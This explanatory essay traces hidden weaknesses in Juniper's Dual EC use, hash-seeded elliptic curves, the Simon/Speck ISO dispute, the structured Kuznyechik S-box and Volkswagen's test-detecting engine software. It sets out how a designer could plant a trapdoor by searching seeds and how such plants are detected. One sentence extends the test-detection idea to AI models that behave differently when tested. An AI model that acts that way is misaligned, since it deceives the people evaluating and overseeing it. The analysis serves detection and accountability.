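Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, began using alternative points in October 2008 and was still using them in December 2013, when Kelsey said that, as far as NIST knew, nobody ever had. The points were in ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed this history in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* by reverse engineering dozens of versions of the software.

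In October 2013, a month after the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers that its use of Dual EC should be safe because it replaced NIST's points with its own and passed the output through another generator, X9.31, which would hide the raw numbers an attacker needs.

The program used a counter to track how many bytes X9.31 had produced, and stopped at 32. A routine that ran just before had already set the same counter to 32, so X9.31 never ran and the program handed out raw Dual EC output. The 2008 release also lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes of a block, so the old nonces would have been too short and the new ones were ideal.

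Juniper's statement about the points was out of date. Around the summer of 2012, someone had gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. Every later release that Checkoway and colleagues examined, up to December 2015, contained the intruder's Q.

Juniper disclosed "unauthorized code" on 17 December 2015. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), which records cryptographers' Twitter discussion two days later, compares the case to a house with a backdoor where Juniper had changed the locks, and then someone broke in and changed them again. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q, and the company committed to removing Dual EC only after press coverage. It has never explained how it generated that Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone could read its customers' traffic between 2008 and 2012.

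Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the weakness by installing their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypting its connections from recorded traffic. No test of the output could have revealed the intruder's change, because numbers made with one Q look like numbers made with another. But anyone who could read the program could have seen that it skipped the X9.31 generator. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS as using X9.31 missed this. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug also missed it, until Willem Pinckaers noticed the shared counter.

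### Constants that others can recompute

The remedy that the NSA had told Johnson not to discuss is a verifiably generated constant, which is published with the procedure that produced it. The procedure uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length so that nobody can work backwards from a chosen number to a text. For Dual EC, the designer would publish a text called a seed, hash it and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

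This works well against the backdoor in Dual EC. The designer gets Q without knowing d, and would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find it. Trying a billion seeds doesn't help, because the problem is equally hard for each resulting point. As Certicom's application noted, P must also be verifiable or fixed in advance. Otherwise, the designer could start from Q and choose P = eQ.

Deriving constants from hashed seeds protects less well against a rare flaw in one number than against a secret relation between two. A standard for elliptic-curve cryptography has to specify a curve, and some curves are easy to break. Suppose that a designer secretly knows of a flaw that affects one in a million of the curves the public considers safe. The designer can hash one seed after another until one gives a flawed curve, then publish that seed. This contradicts Certicom's claim in a 2010 standard,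 quoted by SafeCurves, that with curves derived from hashed seeds "no trapdoors can have been placed in the parameters during their generation". As the BADA55 Research Team points out, users who check the result verify only a hash computation, not that the designer picked the seed at random. The team generated about 250 such curves to demonstrate the problem.

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, work out what such a search involves. They write, tongue in cheek, as advisers to a saboteur, and do not claim that anyone sabotaged an existing curve. If a fraction ε of acceptable curves has the flaw and the designer can choose among n of them, the chance that at least one is flawed is

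1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For a flaw that affects one curve in a million, this gives:

| Acceptable curves to choose from | Chance that at least one has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

If the seeds can be chosen freely, only computing time limits n. In a sample of a million 224-bit curves, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues found that about one in 270 had a prime number of points, the most restrictive of the usual requirements. Finding a million acceptable curves would therefore take about 270 million attempts. One of their programs took 78 minutes to test 1,131 slightly larger curves on a single processor core, about four seconds per curve. At that speed, a thousand cores would finish in roughly two weeks.

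Designers who give up the free choice of seed and start from a familiar mathematical constant, known as a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, still have many options. The public has accepted sines, square roots, cube roots, the golden ratio, e (here the base of natural logarithms) and 1/π in various algorithms. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues limited themselves to 17 constants and their reciprocals, which gives 34 starting points. A designer also has to choose a hash function, a way of turning the constant into bits and a rule for what to do when a curve fails a test, and could defend several options for each. If these details amount to 15 binary choices, there are 34 × 2¹⁵, or about 1.1 million, defensible procedures. Each produces its own curve, so the chance that at least one curve has the one-in-a-million flaw is about 67%.

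Bernstein, Chou and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Plausible variations on the procedure behind the Brainpool curves, a set published in 2005, gave them more than a million curves. Variations on a Microsoft proposal, which takes the smallest numbers that pass the tests, gave hundreds of thousands. One of their demonstration curves starts from cos(1), and its documentation could be entirely true. A reader can confirm that the procedure yields the curve, but can't see which other procedures the designer tried and dropped.

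Fixed procedures still help. If the flaw affected one curve in a billion, a designer with 1.1 million procedures to choose from would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it, whereas a designer who could choose any seed could keep searching. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues base their range for ε, the fraction of curves with the flaw, on known attacks. Depending on the attack, these work against between one in sixteen and about one in 34 million curves not designed to resist them. A designer could remove most of the remaining freedom by publishing the whole procedure first and later taking the seed from an event that nobody controls, such as a public lottery draw.

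Somebody also has to do the check. The Brainpool standard came with data for verifying its curves, but the BADA55 Research Team found that the standard's published procedure does not produce any of the Brainpool curves below 512 bits. A different procedure that does produce them appeared a few years after the standard. Apparently nobody had tried to verify the curves before relying on them.

### Simon and Speck

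The NSA began its next attempt at an international standard amid distrust over Dual EC. In June 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices. The ciphers use only simple operations such as XOR, addition and bit rotation, so they had no obvious place for a pair of constants like P and Q. But the NSA gave no account of their security, although designers normally list the attacks they tried and explain why they chose each number, including the number of rounds.

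In October 2014 the NSA's proposal reached the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations vote. ANSI, which leads the American delegation, said that it had forwarded the proposal without endorsing it. Experts from several countries had reservations from the start, but others did not. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them. Even so, iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* quotes him as saying that trust in US government participants was "non-existent" after Dual EC. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of the designers argued that it was not their job to provide a design rationale.

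In a ballot in early 2017, 15 countries approved the draft and 8 rejected it, leaving it just short of the required two-thirds. Several of the eight cited the missing rationale. The NSA then changed its position. That June, it published a rationale and withdrew the versions with blocks smaller than 128 bits. Critics found that the part on security mostly cited analysis by outsiders. Ashur and Luykx, who took part in the ISO discussions as opponents, complained in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018) that many questions remained open.

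Much of the argument concerned the safety margin, the share of a cipher's rounds that no known attack reaches. The NSA put it above 25% for every version. ISO experts recalculated it from the agency's own figures. Simon with 128-bit blocks and keys has 68 rounds. According to the rationale, the best single chain of differences or linear relations covers 37, and the combined effect of many chains might "very conservatively" add half as many again. With one more round at each end, an attack would reach

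37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds

which leaves a margin of about 15%. The designers replied that readers had mistaken a deliberately cautious upper limit for an estimate, and changed the 50% to 25%. On that figure an attack reaches about 48 rounds and the margin is 29%. The agency's claim thus depended on a number for which it cited published work and its own internal analysis, and delegates could not examine the internal part.

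According to delegates who opposed the ciphers, the NSA's representatives also declined to say whether the agency had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of others. Tech Monitor reports a similar complaint about unanswered questions on how Simon expands its key. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, said in remarks reproduced by East Carolina University, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you". Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, answered that both ciphers had undergone several years of detailed study. According to Tech Monitor, the agency publicly called them "good block ciphers with solid security" and said it had submitted them so that products important to national security would include strong algorithms.

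None of these complaints is evidence of a backdoor, and the withheld criteria of DES turned out to strengthen it. A fuller rationale would have shown which attacks the designers had considered, but if the NSA had answered "no" to the question about unknown attacks, the delegates would have had only its word for it. They therefore had to decide how much unexplained design they would accept from the NSA. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. The working group added that its decision was not a statement about the security or quality of the algorithms.

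## Streebog and Kuznyechik: a design claim contradicted by analysis

When ISO's working group voted on Simon and Speck, it was also considering a Russian block cipher called Kuznyechik. Its designers did explain how they made the cipher's most important table, but an outside cryptographer then found a pattern in the table that their explanation does not account for.

### One table in two standards

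Russia adopted the hash function Streebog as a national standard in 2012 and the block cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both were designed by TC26, a committee supervised by the Federal Security Service (FSB). They use the same S-box, called π, a table that replaces each byte with another. No two inputs give the same output, so π is a permutation of the 256 byte values. As in DES, the security of both algorithms depends heavily on this table. The standards list its entries without explaining them.

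The designers gave several accounts of π's origin. *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) translates 2013 slides by Vasily Shishkin, who later spoke for the design team at ISO. Shishkin compared two ways of getting an S-box. A known mathematical family gives nearly the best scores on the usual tests but has an obvious structure, while a random search gives somewhat worse scores and no pronounced structure. In November 2017 the Russian delegation told ISO that the designers had drawn S-boxes at random until they found a good one, according to *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* by Orr Dunkelman, a University of Haifa cryptographer who took part in the ISO discussions for Israel.

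Several countries still had questions about the table's origin when they voted in June 2018. On 27 September, the project's two editors, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), replied in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* that they were providing all the relevant information known to the designers. According to the memo, the designers made the table for Streebog in 2007, using a "pseudo-random search" that considered five properties.

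| Property | Goal | Value in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability that a given input difference leads to a given output difference | As low as possible | 8/128 |
| Strongest correlation between an XOR of input bits and an XOR of output bits | As low as possible | 28/256 |
| Lowest algebraic degree among the output bits and their combinations, for the table and its inverse | As high as possible | 7 |
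| Independent equations linking input and output bits, of degree up to 2 and up to 3 | As few as possible | 0 and 441 |
| Bytes that the table leaves unchanged | None | None |

The first two properties concern differential and linear cryptanalysis, and the next two concern attacks that treat the cipher as a system of equations. Anyone can recompute the values from the table. The first two denominators seem to be swapped. A correlation of 28/256 would be better than the 32/256 of the S-box in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, and no known S-box of this size achieves that.

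The memo then made a claim that is harder to check: "No secret structure was enforced during construction of the S-box." It added that any transformation obviously has many representations.

### Three ways to compute the same table

By then, cryptographers at the University of Luxembourg had found two structures in π. Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2016), in *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1 (Full Version)*, showed how to compute it from smaller parts. Their method splits a byte into two four-bit halves and uses each half to change the other. This resembles the rounds of DES, with multiplication in place of XOR, but linear steps before and after hide the arrangement. Using this structure makes a circuit 2.5 times smaller in area and eight times faster. But the parts were puzzling. One of the small S-boxes always turns a certain input difference into the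 same output difference, which is the worst possible behaviour under differential cryptanalysis.

*Exponential S-Boxes* (Perrin and Udovenko, 2016) described a second structure, which used logarithms and linked π to the S-box of BelT, a Belarusian cipher. Perrin and Udovenko found some of the structure's components inelegant and doubted that the designers had used it. In 2019, Perrin published a third, much simpler structure, which he named the TKlog after the committee.

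It relies on multiplying bytes as elements of a finite field with 256 elements, where addition is XOR. Multiplying a byte by α, the byte 2, means shifting its bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, XORing the result with 29. Starting from 1, repeated multiplication by α gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 29, 58 and so on, and it reaches all 255 nonzero bytes before returning to 1. Every nonzero byte is therefore αᵏ for exactly one k from 0 to 254, called the byte's discrete logarithm. It is easy to find because there are only 255 possibilities.

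Since 255 = 17 × 15, the nonzero bytes form 17 groups of 15, and k can be written as i + 17j, where i is the group number (0 to 16) and j is the position within the group (0 to 14). For groups 1 to 16, π looks up i in one short list and j in another, then XORs the two results. The second list contains the 15 powers of α¹⁷, which together with 0 form a 16-element field inside the larger one. The byte 0 and the members of group 0 map to the remaining 16 outputs.

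Perrin and Bonnetain (2019), in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, give the formulas:

π(0) = κ(0)

π(α^(17j)) = κ(16 − j), for j from 1 to 15

π(α^(i + 17j)) = κ(16 − i) ⊕ (α¹⁷)^s(j), for i from 1 to 16 and j from 0 to 14

If x is written as four binary digits, κ(x) is 252 XORed with 48 if the first digit is 1, 36 if the second is 1, 38 if the third is 1, and 18 if the fourth is 1. The function s maps the numbers from 0 to 14, in order, to 0, 12, 9, 8, 7, 4, 14, 6, 5, 10, 2, 11, 1, 3, 13.

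The first three entries of the table can be checked by hand:

- π(0) = κ(0) = 252.
- The byte 1 equals α²⁵⁵, or α^(17 × 15), so π(1) = κ(1) = 252 ⊕ 18 = 238.
- The byte 2 is α itself, so i = 1 and j = 0. Here κ(15) = 252 ⊕ 18 ⊕ 38 ⊕ 36 ⊕ 48 = 220, and since s(0) = 0, the other term is 1. The result is π(2) = 220 ⊕ 1 = 221.

*On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2020) provides a short script that produces all 256 entries in the same way. Twenty numbers and a multiplication rule are enough to rebuild the whole table, so the dispute is about whether the structure could have arisen by chance, not whether it exists.

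### The chance of a random match

There are 256 × 255 × … × 1 = 256! permutations of 256 values, or about 2¹⁶⁸⁴. To count the TKlogs among them, Perrin multiplies the number of options for each part:

- There are 16 suitable rules for multiplying bytes.
- The four numbers that κ XORs in can take 240 × 224 × 192 × 128, or about 2^30.3, sets of values. The first can be any of the 240 bytes outside the small field, and each further number must lie outside everything that XORs of the small field and the earlier numbers can produce.
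- The starting value, here 252, can be any of 2⁸ bytes.
- The function s can put 15 numbers in 15!, or about 2^40.3, orders.

The product is about 2^82.6. The chance that a permutation drawn at random is a TKlog is therefore

2^82.6 / 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹

Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

The designers said, however, that they had looked for a random table with good scores, and a table selected this way is no longer typical. Perrin (2020), in *ISO Update*, estimates how selective such a search would have been. About one random permutation in 2^80.6 does as well as π against differential cryptanalysis, one in 2^34.4 against linear cryptanalysis, and one in 2^14.2 against the related boomerang attack. If these three criteria were independent, about 2¹⁵⁵⁵ permutations would meet all of them. Even if every TKlog were among those, a permutation picked from them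 at random would be a TKlog with a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁴⁷², so selecting for good scores does not explain the pattern.

The estimate for differential cryptanalysis also casts doubt on the search itself. *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records that ISO delegates in Tel Aviv in April 2019 asked Shishkin whether the designers had discarded each failed candidate or adjusted it to make the next one. Shishkin said that they had drawn the candidates independently. At one success in 2^80.6 draws, the search would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ draws on average. A million computers that each tested a billion candidates a second would need about 58 years.

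Gradual adjustment can reach such scores much faster. Perrin lists an S-box from the Ukrainian cipher Kalyna that was found this way and resists differential cryptanalysis even better. But Shishkin's answer ruled out this method for π.

According to the same minutes, Shishkin said that the designers chose each candidate one byte at a time and checked afterwards whether it was a permutation. Taken literally, this could not have worked, because only about one in 2³⁶⁴ lists of 256 bytes contains every byte value exactly once. The minutes may not record his answer accurately, since Perrin reports that the designers privately described a standard shuffle, which always produces a permutation.

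### Patterns chosen after the fact

A general objection to calculations like Perrin's is that every particular permutation has a probability of one in 2¹⁶⁸⁴, so an analyst who studies a random table for long enough can make it look extraordinary by defining a family around whatever turns up. Perrin defined the TKlog family after studying π. He acknowledges the danger in his slides with a deliberately bad example, which scores each permutation by the number of entries it shares with π. Almost no permutation scores as highly as π, but this isn't evidence that π is unusual, because anyone could define such a score for any table.

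*Anomalies and Vector Space Search* (Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian, 2019) deals with this by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces the table. This measure doesn't refer to logarithms, groups or any other pattern. A C program for π has 165 characters of seven bits each, or 1,155 bits. There are fewer than 2¹¹⁵⁶ strings of that length or shorter, and each produces at most one table, so programs this short can produce at most 2¹¹⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁶⁸⁴ permutations. The chance that a random permutation has a C program this short, for any reason, is therefore at most 2⁻⁵²⁸.

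Other programmers took up the challenge of shortening the code. In a July 2019 talk, *Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin cites a 78-byte (624-bit) version in machine code for ordinary PC processors, which lowers the bound to about 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁹.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for π, making the program one symbol long. The designers argued similarly that the short program was evidence about C and not about π. But C and the processor's instruction set are older than the table, so nobody could have fitted them to it. A language would also have to be extremely unusual to save hundreds of bits on one arbitrary table.

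Bonnetain and colleagues conclude that permutations drawn uniformly at random have essentially the same cryptographic properties and never have a simpler description. They call several of the designers' claims "factually incorrect".

### The designers' replies

The memo is right that any transformation has many representations, and π has at least three, but a random table has none much shorter than the list of its entries. At the Tel Aviv meeting, Shishkin argued that people could find some such structure in almost any S-box. According to Perrin, the designers later supported this claim by listing the kinds of S-box in the published literature. They counted about 2¹⁴⁸⁸ permutations with one of these structures and argued that this was approaching the total number of permutations. The total is 2¹⁹⁶ times larger, so only about one random permutation in 10⁵⁹ would have any of the listed structures.

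The designers also pointed out that the AES S-box has a strong algebraic structure and that nobody objects to it. But the AES designers published the formula and their reasons for choosing it, and noted that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could replace the S-box with another. BelT is similar. Agievich, one of its designers, wrote in *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)* (2019) that they had announced their method in 2002, and linked to code that generates the table. Readers can recompute both S-boxes, just as they can recompute a verifiably generated constant.

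Nobody could repeat the search with the procedure in the memo. Stephan Krenn, an Austrian delegate, said that doing so would require more exact limits for the five properties. Tanja Lange, one of the cryptographers who had studied Dual EC, asked the Russian side to try to regenerate the procedure, but the designers said they had lost the program. In Paris in October 2019, the alleged designer of the S-box still maintained to Perrin that the table was random and the program was lost.

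Part of the memo could still be true. The designers may have filled in the TKlog formulas with random numbers, tested the results for the five properties and kept a table that did well. That would be a pseudorandom search, and far more practical than drawing from all permutations. Perrin considers that description misleading. He compares it to promising five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000, then rolling a die and returning 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3. Such a search would also contradict the memo's statement that no secret structure was enforced.

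Shishkin and Marshalko may have believed what they wrote. They were describing work from eleven years earlier, and Shishkin told ISO that the Russian side had not known of Perrin's construction. Perrin himself raises the possibility that someone else compromised the generation process. The counting arguments show that the published account was false or left out the most important step, but not who knew this.

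### No known attack

A false account of how the designers made a table doesn't prove that the table contains a backdoor. Perrin stressed that he had found no attack that used the structure, and he recorded none when he last updated his page in February 2020. Dunkelman's slides, from the same year, also report no attack on Kuznyechik.

Perrin was concerned because Arnaud Bannier had shown that a cipher with a certain kind of backdoor needs an S-box that maps one set of groups of bytes onto another. Each group in both sets consists of the results of XORing one constant with every byte in a fixed collection. The output groups of π are almost exactly of this kind, but its input groups are defined by multiplication, so π does not meet Bannier's condition.

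The standard gives a second component of Streebog as a 64 × 64 grid of zeros and ones. Perrin found that it is equivalent to an 8 × 8 grid of bytes based on the same multiplication rule as π. He also found that it interacts with both kinds of groups, but had not worked out the consequences. The designers had not disclosed the simpler form, although such grids are common and AES openly uses one.

The motive is also unclear. The structure allows compact circuits, which would be an innocent reason to choose it, but manufacturers could benefit only if the designers told them about it. In the message that prompted Agievich's reply, Perrin wrote that he could not think of a good reason to use this structure and keep it secret. Outsiders could later confirm by experiment that the hidden criteria of DES had a protective purpose, but nobody has shown anything similar for π. Shishkin himself called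 π sub-optimal and said the designers would have changed it if they had known of its properties.

Shishkin argued that a deliberate weakness would be "dumb", because Russia uses both algorithms to protect its own classified information. Lange replied that the United States had recommended Dual EC for government use too. Dunkelman did not believe that the designers had planted a backdoor, but wanted to know how the structure affected security.

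### ISO's decision

ISO had already added Streebog to its hash function standard in October 2018. Kuznyechik was still only proposed for the block cipher standard, and ISO had merged that proposal with one for SM4, a Chinese cipher. In Tel Aviv, delegates from Denmark, Austria, Britain, the United States, France and Germany asked for an explanation or more time. Krenn said the experts were not alleging an intentional backdoor. The Russian delegates answered that nobody had presented an attack, and asked why the group was acting on a mere concern when its standards still included SHA-1, a hash function that researchers had broken.

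The meeting agreed to study the matter for six months. Among other things, it asked national bodies whether they knew of an attack on either algorithm, and how likely a stated method of generating S-boxes was to produce a TKlog. A French delegate asked whether the designers could replace the S-box. Shishkin said this would be very difficult because Russia and other former Soviet countries had standardised the algorithms, and a colleague added that many products already contained them.

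ISO cancelled the Kuznyechik project in Paris in October 2019, according to Dunkelman. The amendment that ISO/IEC (2021) eventually published names only SM4 in its title. Streebog, with the same S-box, was still in the hash standard in January 2020.

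## Volkswagen's engine software: a test-detection rule under another name

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars was secret, unlike the S-box of Streebog, but outsiders could measure the exhaust. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The engine software had a rule that recognised the official emissions test. When a drive did not match the test, the software switched to settings that let out far more pollution. Volkswagen left the rule out of its applications to US regulators, but its supplier's internal documents described it in detail, under a name that suggested it concerned engine noise.

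### What manufacturers had to declare

To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, applicants had to submit results from the official laboratory test, and describe in detail and justify every "auxiliary emission control device". This means any part of the design that senses a condition such as temperature, speed or gear and adjusts the emission controls in response.

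Many such devices are legitimate. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. US law makes four exceptions:

- The official test already includes those conditions to a substantial degree.
- The device protects the vehicle against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
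- The device operates only in emergency vehicles.

The core of the European definition uses the same words, as ICCT's *Defeat Devices Under the U.S. and EU Passenger Vehicle Emissions Testing Regulations* (2016) sets out. (ICCT is the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation.)

Neither definition requires an intent to cheat. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of the Volkswagen software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes an earlier case. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel-air mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide above the limit. Testers never detected the excess because they ran the official test with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

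The EPA could judge whether a device was justified only if the manufacturer had listed it, so it relied on manufacturers to submit complete lists. Volkswagen's applications came with a signed statement that "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief" its emission controls would not cause an unreasonable risk to public health. The statement did not address whether the list was complete. Volkswagen also attached a label to each engine falsely stating that the vehicle conformed to the emissions rules.

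### Road measurements and the notice of violation

The people who found the discrepancy had set out to show that diesel cars could be clean. The US had strict limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases in diesel exhaust. ICCT wanted to use cars sold in the US to convince European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and it gave the work to a team at West Virginia University. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers, dates the request to November 2012. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387.

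In spring 2013 the team fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California. According to ICCT, they also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the three in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. Thompson, Carder and colleagues delivered the final report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, in May 2014.

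The EPA had certified these models based on laboratory results. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed and another 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A faulty part, a poor choice of settings or a hidden rule might each have produced these ratios.

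Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. When regulators confronted its employees about the software in the summer of 2015, the company at first denied using a defeat device. On 3 September, its engineers admitted to the California regulator that it had used one. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, covering 2.0-litre diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. A week later, the agency announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks on manufacturers.

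Unlike a backdoor that waits for a secret string, the hidden behaviour in the Volkswagen cars appeared on nearly any ordinary drive. The official test was one of the few conditions that kept it off, so repeating that test would never have revealed it, but testing three cars outside those test conditions was enough. The official test's limitation also applies to tests of AI models that behave differently when tested.

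### A condition named after noise

Sending part of a diesel engine's exhaust back into the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the car's particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load. The company had to make it last 120,000. Settings that kept nitrogen oxides low in the test but produced less soot on the road would make the filter last longer.

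The settings came from the EDC17, an engine control unit made by Bosch. Bosch develops the unit's software, and each carmaker adapts it by filling in constants, such as thresholds and curves. For every release, Bosch writes "function sheets", which diagram how each part of the software turns inputs into outputs. The sheets are confidential, but enthusiasts who modify their engines trade them on websites, where Contag and colleagues obtained theirs. The researchers could not be certain that the sheets were genuine, but the sheets carried Bosch's copyright notice and showed no sign of tampering, and key parts matched the code in the cars' firmware, the program stored in the control unit.

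One of these documents has 8,771 pages, and page 3,102 shows the logic of a *kundenspezifische Akustikbedingung*, or "customer-specific acoustic condition". The customer is Volkswagen. The condition is 1 for the clean settings, which pass the test, and 0 for normal driving. It becomes 1 when the engine starts if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, the usual pressure about 2,000 metres above sea level. Nearly every start meets these requirements, so nearly every trip begins with the clean settings.

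The software then checks for signs that the car is not in a test. One is that a set time has passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point. Another is that the engine has turned more than a set number of times. From May 2007, the software also compared the trip with the official tests.

An official test prescribes the car's speed at every moment, and regulators publish this schedule so that anyone can repeat the test. The schedule also determines how far the car should have travelled after any number of seconds. For each test, the carmaker enters two curves, one slightly below this distance and one slightly above. If the car's actual distance falls outside the curves, the software rules out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it has ruled out every test on its list, the acoustic condition changes to 0.

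This design favors the error that is safer for the manufacturer. If the software misclassifies a road trip as a test, the car only runs clean for longer, but if it fails to detect a regulator's test, the car could fail that test.

### A simplified example

Suppose that the list contains a single test and that the carmaker allows half a kilometre either way. The numbers here are invented.

| Time since start | Distance in the test | Allowed range | Car in the laboratory | Car on the road |
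|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.0 km | 0.5–1.5 km | 1.0 km | 1.2 km |
| 6 minutes | 2.5 km | 2.0–3.0 km | 2.4 km | 2.9 km |
| 9 minutes | 4.5 km | 4.0–5.0 km | 4.5 km | 5.8 km |
| 12 minutes | 6.0 km | 5.5–6.5 km | 6.1 km | 6.3 km |

In the laboratory, the driver follows the prescribed speeds, so the car stays inside the range and keeps the clean settings. On the road, the car leaves the range before the ninth minute, and the software switches to the road settings. Traffic then slows the car, and its distance is back inside the range by the twelfth minute, but the software keeps the road settings because it has already ruled out a test.

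A wider range protects the manufacturer if a laboratory driver is slightly fast or slow, but the software also mistakes more road trips for tests. Four firmware versions for the Passat, which seem to date from 3 December 2014, had some very loose ranges, one of which fitted ten different official tests. These versions therefore added a second check, which ruled out a loosely defined test if the steering wheel was more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second. A car in a laboratory stands on rollers and nobody needs to steer it. Contag and colleagues point out that the California regulator was already investigating Volkswagen when this check appeared.

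### Scanning 963 firmware images

To learn how common the rule was, Contag and colleagues collected 963 firmware images, each a copy of one version of the control unit's software. Many came from a portal that Volkswagen runs for repair shops. The researchers wrote a program, CurveDiff, that analyses the code without running it and doesn't need the function sheets. It works in three steps:

1. Find pairs of lookups that both start from the same elapsed time but use different curves.
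2. Keep the pairs whose two results serve as a lower and an upper limit for the same quantity, the distance driven.
3. Extract the two curves and check whether the schedule of a known emissions test fits between them.

In the third step, CurveDiff ignores the last tenth of each test because some of the rules stopped matching shortly before the end, when a change of settings would hardly have shown up in the results.

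CurveDiff finished analyzing 924 images, typically in less than two minutes each, and flagged 406 of them, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. The other 73 contained the rule, but its limits were ones that no trip could satisfy, which switched it off. The flagged images date from 2009 to October 2016, more than a year after the EPA's notice.

A flag shows that the software compares trips with official tests but not how it uses the result, and Contag and colleagues call the 406 cases "potential" defeat devices. They therefore traced one effect further and found that in at least 268 of the flagged images, the acoustic condition could alter how much exhaust the engine recirculates. In 247 of those, they confirmed that it did influence the choice of settings.

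CurveDiff finds only rules of this type. The researchers found a different one by hand in the Fiat 500X, which uses the same Bosch unit. The car's catalyst stores nitrogen oxides and has to purge them regularly. One of its two purging schedules can start a purge only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, about as long as an official test. The software doesn't compare the trip with anything, so CurveDiff would have nothing to match.

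### Mechanism and purpose

Bosch's sheets for Volkswagen described the mechanism accurately. An engineer who studied the right page could see that the condition depended on time and distance. The sheets also listed the parts of the engine software that used that condition. In 2005 these were fuel injection and, in some versions, the fuel rail. By 2009 there were nine or ten, including the air supply and the particulate filter.

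The name may have been fair at first, since the way a diesel engine burns its fuel causes its knocking sound, and the condition originally altered only the fuel supply. But noise doesn't seem to explain why the software compared a trip with seven official emissions tests. Someone searching thousands of pages for a rule about emissions could easily have missed one labelled "acoustic". Volkswagen's applications left the rule out, so even a very careful reader couldn't have found it there.

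Bosch's sheet for the Fiat 500X labelled the two purging schedules more openly, as "real driving" and "homologation", the term for official approval of a vehicle. Fiat Chrysler stated in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to operate emission controls only during one. This could be literally true, because a timer does not detect a test, and the schedule that runs during a test also runs for the first 26 minutes of a trip on the road. But the statement did not disclose that the car had two schedules. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their findings.

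The purpose of a device can remain in dispute even when everyone knows that it exists. After the Volkswagen case, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit that they had met in the laboratory, and on average they emitted more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. These carmakers did not hide their devices and claimed that the law exempted them. Some exemptions are valid, so the same reduction in emission control can be legal or illegal, depending on whether the engine needs it. Neither a road test nor the code alone can establish that need, because it depends on what would happen to the engine without the device.

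Outsiders can still narrow down the possibilities. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* presents a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission control through vehicle tests alone, and applies it to two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

### How investigators established intent

The Volkswagen rule was an explicit check, like the secret string in the D-Link router, and nobody could plausibly enter the curves of several official tests by accident. The firmware is therefore good evidence that someone intended to recognise tests. It cannot show who asked for the rule or who knew its purpose. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers write any of the code, and concluded that Bosch had created the defeat device and Volkswagen had enabled it.

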